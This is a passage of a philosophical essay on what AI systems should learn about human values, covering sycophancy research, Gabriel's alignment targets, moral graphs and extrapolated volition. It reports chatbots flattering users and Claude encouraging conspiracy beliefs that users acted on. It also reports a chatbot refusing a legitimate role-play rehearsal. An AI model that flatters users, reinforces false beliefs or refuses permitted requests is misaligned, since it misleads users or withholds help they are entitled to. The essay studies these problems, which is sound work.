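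A desire-first philosopher can also criticise the flattery. Lewis counted as valuable only what people would want to want after vividly imagining what it involved. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, so it tended to leave out what Mara would need to imagine. If she pictured her sister's evening as vividly as her own, she might want to want to apologise. This explanation works only if imagining her sister's hurt would move her, an assumption the value-first explanation doesn't need.

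Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might stop preferring flattery once they recognize it, as they stop trusting a friend whose compliments prove insincere. Researchers could test this by telling people which chatbot they had talked to and asking them to rate its answers again. If the ratings fell, that would suggest people had wanted an honest opinion and thought they were getting one. If the ratings stayed high, people may just like hearing that they are right.

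### Thumbs up, then regret

When people regret following a chatbot's advice, it may be because the advice went against what they value. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such regret in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where both Sharma and McCain then worked. They distinguish "shallow preferences" from values, which they take to be deeper principles that guide a person's judgment across many situations.

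The researchers had Claude models sort 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The models flagged conversations that might give users false beliefs or in which users let Claude make moral judgments or important personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

To learn how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs up more often than average. But the thumbs-up rate was well below average when there were signs that a user had judged or acted against their own values. In typical cases from the December sample, people sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had written,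 then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

The two results come from different groups of conversations, and nobody rated the same advice before and after acting on it, so the results don't show that people approve of such advice and regret it later. The second group's low ratings are also unsurprising, because the models often identified that group by its expressions of regret. Anthropic adds in its summary of the research that people who leave ratings may not be typical users.

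Regret also doesn't always show that someone acted against her values. Many of the messages led the recipient to reject or block the sender. Someone who regrets a message for that reason wanted a warm reply and didn't get one, so acting on one want frustrated another. "It wasn't me" is better evidence that she acted against her values. If Mara let Claude write her sister's birthday letter and her sister loved it, Mara might still be sorry that she hadn't written it herself, because she got the reaction she wanted by a means she didn't value.

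Training on human preferences need not make a chatbot give more bad advice, even if people do give such advice a thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgment. They sampled up to 32 answers to each prompt and picked the one the preference model scored highest. Answers that took over the user's judgment were about as common among these picks as among random ones, so the preference model neither favoured nor much penalised them.

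Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, by contrast, still got a thumbs up more often than average, even when users appeared to have acted on the beliefs. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, with Claude's encouragement, and ended relationships because of them. Most expressed no regret. According to Anthropic, they had usually sought this kind of confirmation and were not passively manipulated.

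A desire-first philosopher can use Baumann's distinction between satisfying a desire and fulfilling it to explain what went wrong, without appealing to any value beyond what these people wanted. A man who asks whether his family is spying on him presumably wants to know the truth. If Claude wrongly tells him that they are, he may be satisfied with the answer, but his desire to know remains unfulfilled.

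This philosopher has a harder time criticising a man who would prefer the conspiracy story even after learning that it was false. She can point to the harm he does his family, or to other things he wants and will lose. If neither applies, she seems to have to say that the story is good for him. A value-first philosopher can say that he is missing something worth having, a true picture of the people around him, but must then explain why it is worth having for a man who wouldn't want it under any conditions. He would give the conversation a thumbs up whichever philosopher is right.

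## What would it take for a machine to learn what people value?

A thumbs up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether she thinks it was worth having, or whether it actually was worth having. Engineers who want a machine to learn either of these have to choose a training target other than the user's liking, and decide what evidence would show progress toward it.

### Six possible targets

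Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an artificial agent might follow. The last column of the table relates them to what people want, what they value and what is valuable.

| Target | What the agent does | What it has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | What she asks for, which may not be what she wants |
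| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | What she wants |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | What she wants |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | What she would want, which may be closer to what she values |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | What is valuable, at least for her |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | What people value |

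Gabriel finds problems with each of the first five. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. An agent that understood his intention would have left his food alone, but people can also intend harm, or intend something foolish because they have the facts wrong. Revealed preferences include addictions and the wish to see other people fail. They also adapt to circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may learn to want very little, and a machine that learned from her would keep offering her very little. Giving people more information may not remove their cruel or self-destructive wants. An agent that served Mara's interests would avoid some of these problems, but it might steal from other people to benefit her.

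Gabriel prefers the sixth target, partly because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, an agent could follow Mara's directions unless doing so would harm someone else. He defines values as facts about what is good or bad, but he grants that in practice an agent can only follow people's *beliefs* about value. So his sixth target is what people value, although his definition suggests that it is what is valuable.

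### Preferences as evidence

An engineer who chooses the sixth target may still have little data except people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think choices can help if the engineer treats preferences as evidence of something deeper. A preference only ranks one option above another. If Mara picks tea over coffee every evening, someone who knew only that ranking might expect her to pick tea over decaffeinated coffee too. Someone who knew that she avoids coffee because it keeps her awake would not assume this.

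On their account, people construct preferences from values and reasons. They first evaluate each option in several ways, such as how kind or how beautiful it is. Then they weigh these evaluations against each other, if they can, and finally they decide.

Suppose that Mara can spend Saturday playing the piano or helping her sister in the garden, and that she rates the piano 8 for beauty and 3 for kindness, and helping 1 for beauty and 8 for kindness. If she weighs beauty and kindness equally, the piano wins by 11 to 9. But if it is her sister's birthday, she may count kindness double, and then helping wins by 17 to 14. From her choices alone, a program might infer that her tastes had changed, but if it had learned how she rates each activity and then weighs the ratings, it could detect that the ratings were the same as before.

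Sometimes people can't weigh their values against each other. Someone who has to choose between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a machine should leave such comparisons unresolved rather than settle them with a score.

They also suggest a way to interpret people's mistakes. A machine could assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and give more weight to decisions they made after longer thought. Mara's plan at breakfast would then count for more than a swipe at midnight. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann thought unavoidable. It seems reasonable, though people can also think for a long time to excuse what they have already decided.

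Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that chatbot developers already use preferences as evidence, even if they describe their work differently. Developers often ask raters which of two answers is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater who picks one is judging it against a standard, not reporting which she would enjoy more, and the program uses her picks to learn the standard. This is a fair description of raters who have instructions, but it is less accurate for users who click a thumbs up, because nobody has told them what standard to apply.

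One proposal is that a general-purpose chatbot should meet the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant is never certain that it knows what a person values, and it doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It recognises that the person's values can matter more than their latest request. It lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it won't help the person harm others.

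None of this shows that value comes before desire. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that the reasons behind a preference may include desires, such as the desire to avoid pain. Perry could agree that Mara's choice between two Saturdays comes from her interest in music and in her sister. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating the ranking of options as basic, and a philosopher who puts desire first need not treat it that way.

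### Thick models of value

If a ranking leaves out too much, a program needs some other way to represent a value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value". Philosophers call a word such as "generous" thick because it describes a person as well as praising her, whereas "good" is thin. A thick model would record why people hold a value, how it relates to their other values, and what it means in their social life. Suppose Mara opens an app because she wants to feel close to her friends. The app records her minutes of use, and the company reports its number of daily users to investors, but nobody has a record of what she was hoping for.

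Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. They describe four kinds of limit that a model could place on what counts as a value:

- It must be something that people regard as part of living well, and not just a means to something else. Acquiring wealth would fail this test.
- It must be connected to people's lives in the right way. For example, it might have to come from dealing with real moral situations.
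- It must hold up across different situations and points of view, as honesty does and a passing fad does not.
- It must improve on an earlier value, either by correcting an error or omission or by reconciling two values that conflict. Respect for the person one is talking to, for instance, can explain when honesty should come before tact.

Mara's clips would probably fail the first test because, however often she watches them, she doesn't regard watching as part of living well. A thick model could therefore separate an addiction from a value, which can't be done by counting the evenings she spends watching.

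The fourth test could help a machine distinguish the friend who talks Mara out of the piano from the video service that changes her tastes. If the friend persuades her, she can say what she had overlooked, whereas if the clips change her tastes, she may be able to say only that she no longer cares. The test isn't foolproof, because people are good at finding reasons afterwards and a persuasive chatbot could supply some. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question.

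Bad values can also pass some of these tests. A burglar may regard cunning as part of living well. The third test might exclude his cunning because it doesn't look good from his victims' point of view, but a rule that excludes it for that reason is more than a grammar and close to a moral principle. So a thick model may be able to separate what people value from what they merely want, but it won't necessarily identify what is valuable. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

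### Building a moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes one of the working examples. The researchers recruited 500 people to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

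A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant about what an AI system should consider when it answers. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot could ask what good the rule was meant to protect, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. The aim was to find out what they pay attention to when making such a choice.

The chatbot also checked that these things mattered to the participant as more than a means. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to be intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the second requirement shows what she cares about. The chatbot put what remained on a "values card", which the participant could edit. One card on abortion was about helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Another was about encouraging her to make her own choice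 without imposing any other agenda.

Next, participants compared values by reading stories written by GPT-4, in which someone moved from the value on one card to the value on another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that situation. The new value may replace the old one by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it against other things that matter. When most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The cards and arrows make up the "moral graph".

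They ranked the values with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value. In a simplified version, each value starts with 1 point and passes its total on to any value that people think is wiser. Suppose people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A. Then B has 1 point, A has 2 and D has 3. If we only counted arrows, A and D would tie.

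The typical participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not come top. People who began with ideological slogans were as likely as others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. On the abortion question, a value called "Informed Autonomy" came from a woman who had considered having an abortion. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues treat this as some evidence that their method can find relevant experience without anyone appointing experts first.

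The biggest weakness is in the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write them so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, and participants may have agreed because the story was well written. They acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. A useful check would be to show other participants a story in which someone changes in the opposite direction.

Participants were about as willing to apply cards from other questions to their own question (38.3% of the time) as cards written for it (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards were too agreeable to reject. They left training a model on the graph for later work, so these results show how people reacted to the graph, not how a machine would behave.

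### What people would want if they knew more

A moral graph records values that people can already express. In *Coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed aiming instead at what people would want under much better conditions. An entry on the online forum LessWrong explains the idea with an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this can work out that Fred would ask for box B if he knew it too, and give him that box.

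LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a machine that would predict what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and then look for the wants they converge on. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky suggests this only for an extremely advanced machine whose builders are extremely confident that they can give it complicated aims.

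This design is desire-first if things are good because people would want them under those conditions. A value-first philosopher could use it too, hoping that people who know more and think better will be better at noticing what is good.

Fred's case is easy because he wants the diamond throughout and is wrong only about where it is. Becoming "more the people we wished we were" is a bigger change. Mara's wish to be someone who practises would then count against her wish for another clip, much as it would under Lewis's theory. But Enoch's demand for a justification applies to each of these extra conditions.

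It would also be hard to check the machine's predictions. Fred can check by opening the box, but if a machine tells Mara that she would want to give up music if she knew everything it knows, she can't tell whether it is right. And if people would still disagree after thinking as fast and knowing as much as the machine, it would have no shared want to act on.

### Written principles

AI companies have taken a simpler approach and written their principles down. Edelman and colleagues call this "values-as-text", and give as examples Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec, a document about how OpenAI's models should behave. They object that a phrase such as "be helpful to users" doesn't specify what would help. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving him the answers would satisfy his immediate want and help him pass. Refusing might help him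 learn, and explaining the ideas without giving the answers might do some of both. The phrase doesn't specify how the chatbot should weigh the student's immediate want against his later needs.

Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate a related problem with Claude 2.1, an early version of Anthropic's chatbot. They asked it to choose the most relevant principle from its constitution at each point in a conversation with a parent whose child wouldn't take his medication. When the parent said they felt overwhelmed, Claude chose a principle about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security", which gives little guidance on how to help.

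These are good objections to short lists of principles, but weaker ones to written principles in general. A longer document could give reasons, rank the principles, and explain when a user's longer-term interests should outweigh a request. Values cards are also written in words that a language model has to interpret. Their advantages are that they give more detail about what to pay attention to in which situations, and that anyone can trace a card back to the people who supplied it.

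### From views about value to designs

The three views of value and desire suggest different aims for a machine.

| View | What the machine should learn | What counts as evidence | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire-first | What people want, or would want in suitable conditions | Choices, ratings and regrets, and what people want after learning more | Serving a habit, or a want that doesn't meet the conditions |
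| Value-first | What is good, as far as anyone can find out | People's considered judgments, their desires, and arguments about what is worthwhile | Serving something worthless, even if everyone would want it |
| No-priority | How people's wants and their standards correct each other | What people want, what they say in its favour, and how both change with experience | Treating either wants or standards as beyond correction |

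Yet designers who disagree about value might build the same machine. Suppose one designer follows Lewis and thinks the good is what people would want to want. Another thinks some things are good whatever anyone wants, but desires are fallible signs of what is good. Both would have the machine ask Mara at breakfast about her plans, give less weight to what she does at midnight, and check later whether she was glad. Both could use a moral graph, the first as evidence of what people would want to want and the second as testimony about what is good. A designer who thinks neither value nor desire comes first could use it as a record of how people correct their values.

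Designers who agree about value might also build different machines. One follower of Perry might count every click, because for Perry any interest creates value. Another might interview people, because clicks are a poor guide to interests that last for years. A value-first designer who doubts that anyone can reliably identify the good might build a machine that simply follows lawful instructions.

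If Mara knew all the relevant facts, thought about it calmly for a year, and still wanted to want to spend her evenings watching clips, the two designers who built the same machine would disagree about her. The follower of Lewis would think there was nothing more to learn about what is good for her. The other designer could still ask whether she was missing something, though whether the machine should do anything about it would be a separate question.

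### Who is the machine to say?

A phone that refused to play the next clip because Mara values the piano would be treating her like a child. Any machine that aims at something other than what a person wants now risks this kind of paternalism. Value-first designs run the risk because they aim at what is good whether or not she wants it, but a machine that overrules her because of what she *would* want if she knew more is no less paternalistic.

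Many people dislike the idea of a machine steering them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers to a survey question about how an AI model should behave. They found that 18% of respondents opposed a model that influences users or is biased, while about 1% wanted a model to influence users. Some said the human should make the decision.

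Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would agree. In their view, a good assistant helps a person make an informed choice and doesn't try to run her life. A machine can learn what Mara values without enforcing it, and she may value making her own decisions. It could ask at midnight whether she wants to go on, and then do as she says.

But leaving the decision to Mara doesn't make the machine neutral. A service that plays the next clip automatically makes it easier to stay than to leave. It also isn't always clear which of her decisions to respect. If she asks in the afternoon for the app to lock at eleven, and at midnight asks for it to unlock, the machine has to go against one of her requests. It seems fair to keep the lock on if she set it herself and can remove it the next morning, because then she is limiting herself. It would be different if the company set the lock because it had inferred from her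 behaviour that she would be better off with one.

Protective rules can also keep a chatbot from giving someone what they need. One person in the survey wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, and the chatbot refused to play the parent. The rule was presumably there to prevent hurtful language, but this person had a good reason for wanting to hear it.

### Saying what sounds good

People may describe their values in a flattering way. In the survey, 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, far more than asked for anything else. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 conversations between participants and chatbots. Twelve contained answers with factual claims, and in nine of those the answer had at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes.

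These two users may have sincerely cared about truth but not noticed the mistakes. An expert on Italian comics did catch a chatbot inventing things, while another user dismissed accurate answers about Covid vaccines as propaganda. When people care about truth but are bad at recognising it, their choices are worse evidence of what they value than their words are.

Some people claim values they don't hold. Klingefjord and colleagues hope this is harder to do when an interviewer asks people what they pay attention to when making choices. Such questions seem a good safeguard against slogans, but the researchers don't claim they would stop someone who set out to deceive.

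People whose behaviour falls short of their stated values are not always flattering themselves. If Mara says that she values practising but has practised only twice this month, she may be telling the truth about what she wants to want. A machine could offer to remind her. If she accepts the reminders and is glad of them even when they are inconvenient, her response is better evidence of what she values than either her words or her record of practice. The experiment with recommendations based on people's ideals also suggests that stated ideals are not just for show.

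### When people disagree

Truthfulness was the only value in the survey that more than a quarter of respondents supported, and people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with reliable sources, some wanted the view of experts, and some wanted unpopular opinions they thought others were suppressing. Of those who mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were for them and 23% against.

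These figures are rough. The answers averaged 40 words, and someone who didn't mention a value may just not have thought of it. The respondents were all English-speaking crowdworkers. Two people who sorted the same answers by value agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the disagreements are too large for careless sorting to explain.

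Some disagreements don't need a common solution. A chatbot can sound human to people who like that and more formal to everyone else. If a developer trains it on everyone's pooled choices, the minority may get what the majority prefers. Many respondents already distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do on request. But safety restrictions also protect people who aren't using the chatbot, so a user who wants instructions for hurting someone can't be allowed to decide alone whether the chatbot gives them.

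Developers can't easily solve this by trying to speak for everyone. In one principle of its 2023 constitution, Anthropic asked for the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-western audience. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that this principle reduces many different perspectives to a single instruction.

The moral graph does better because it records which situations people have in mind. Someone who values tact with the bereaved may not disagree with someone who values bluntness between colleagues. Klingefjord and colleagues left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of cases. That small share is encouraging, but it comes from three questions in one country. Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to identify the true moral theory. A value-first philosopher can accept this as a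 way of living together while still believing that some of those people are wrong.

### When people value the wrong things

A machine could learn perfectly what people value and still serve something worthless or cruel. For a value-first philosopher, this is the most serious problem with every method that starts by asking people what they value.

Gabriel gives three reasons for following people's beliefs about value anyway. The beliefs may be roughly true. Even if they are not, shared moral beliefs help people cooperate and live together. And a machine that follows a community's moral beliefs is less likely to serve someone's malicious aims. The last two reasons work only if the community's beliefs are decent, because in a society that approves of slavery, shared moral beliefs help slave owners cooperate.

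Edelman and colleagues show that a ranking of preferences can record that people came to prefer the abolition of slavery, but not that they had good reasons to change their minds. A moral graph could record the change as a gain in wisdom. Whether it would have done so at the time would have depended on whom the researchers interviewed. Interviews with slave owners alone might have produced a graph that ranked good order on the plantation above freedom. Interviewing enslaved people as well would have added experience that the owners lacked or ignored.

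Asking everyone what they value still doesn't guarantee the right answer. People can adapt to injustice, as Gabriel's remarks about preferences suggest. A value-first philosopher will say that slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it. A desire-first philosopher who counts informed desires can say that people might have stopped approving if they had clearly understood what slavery was like. Both have reason to want a machine that people can keep correcting, because its designers may have learned accurately what people value at a time when most people are wrong.
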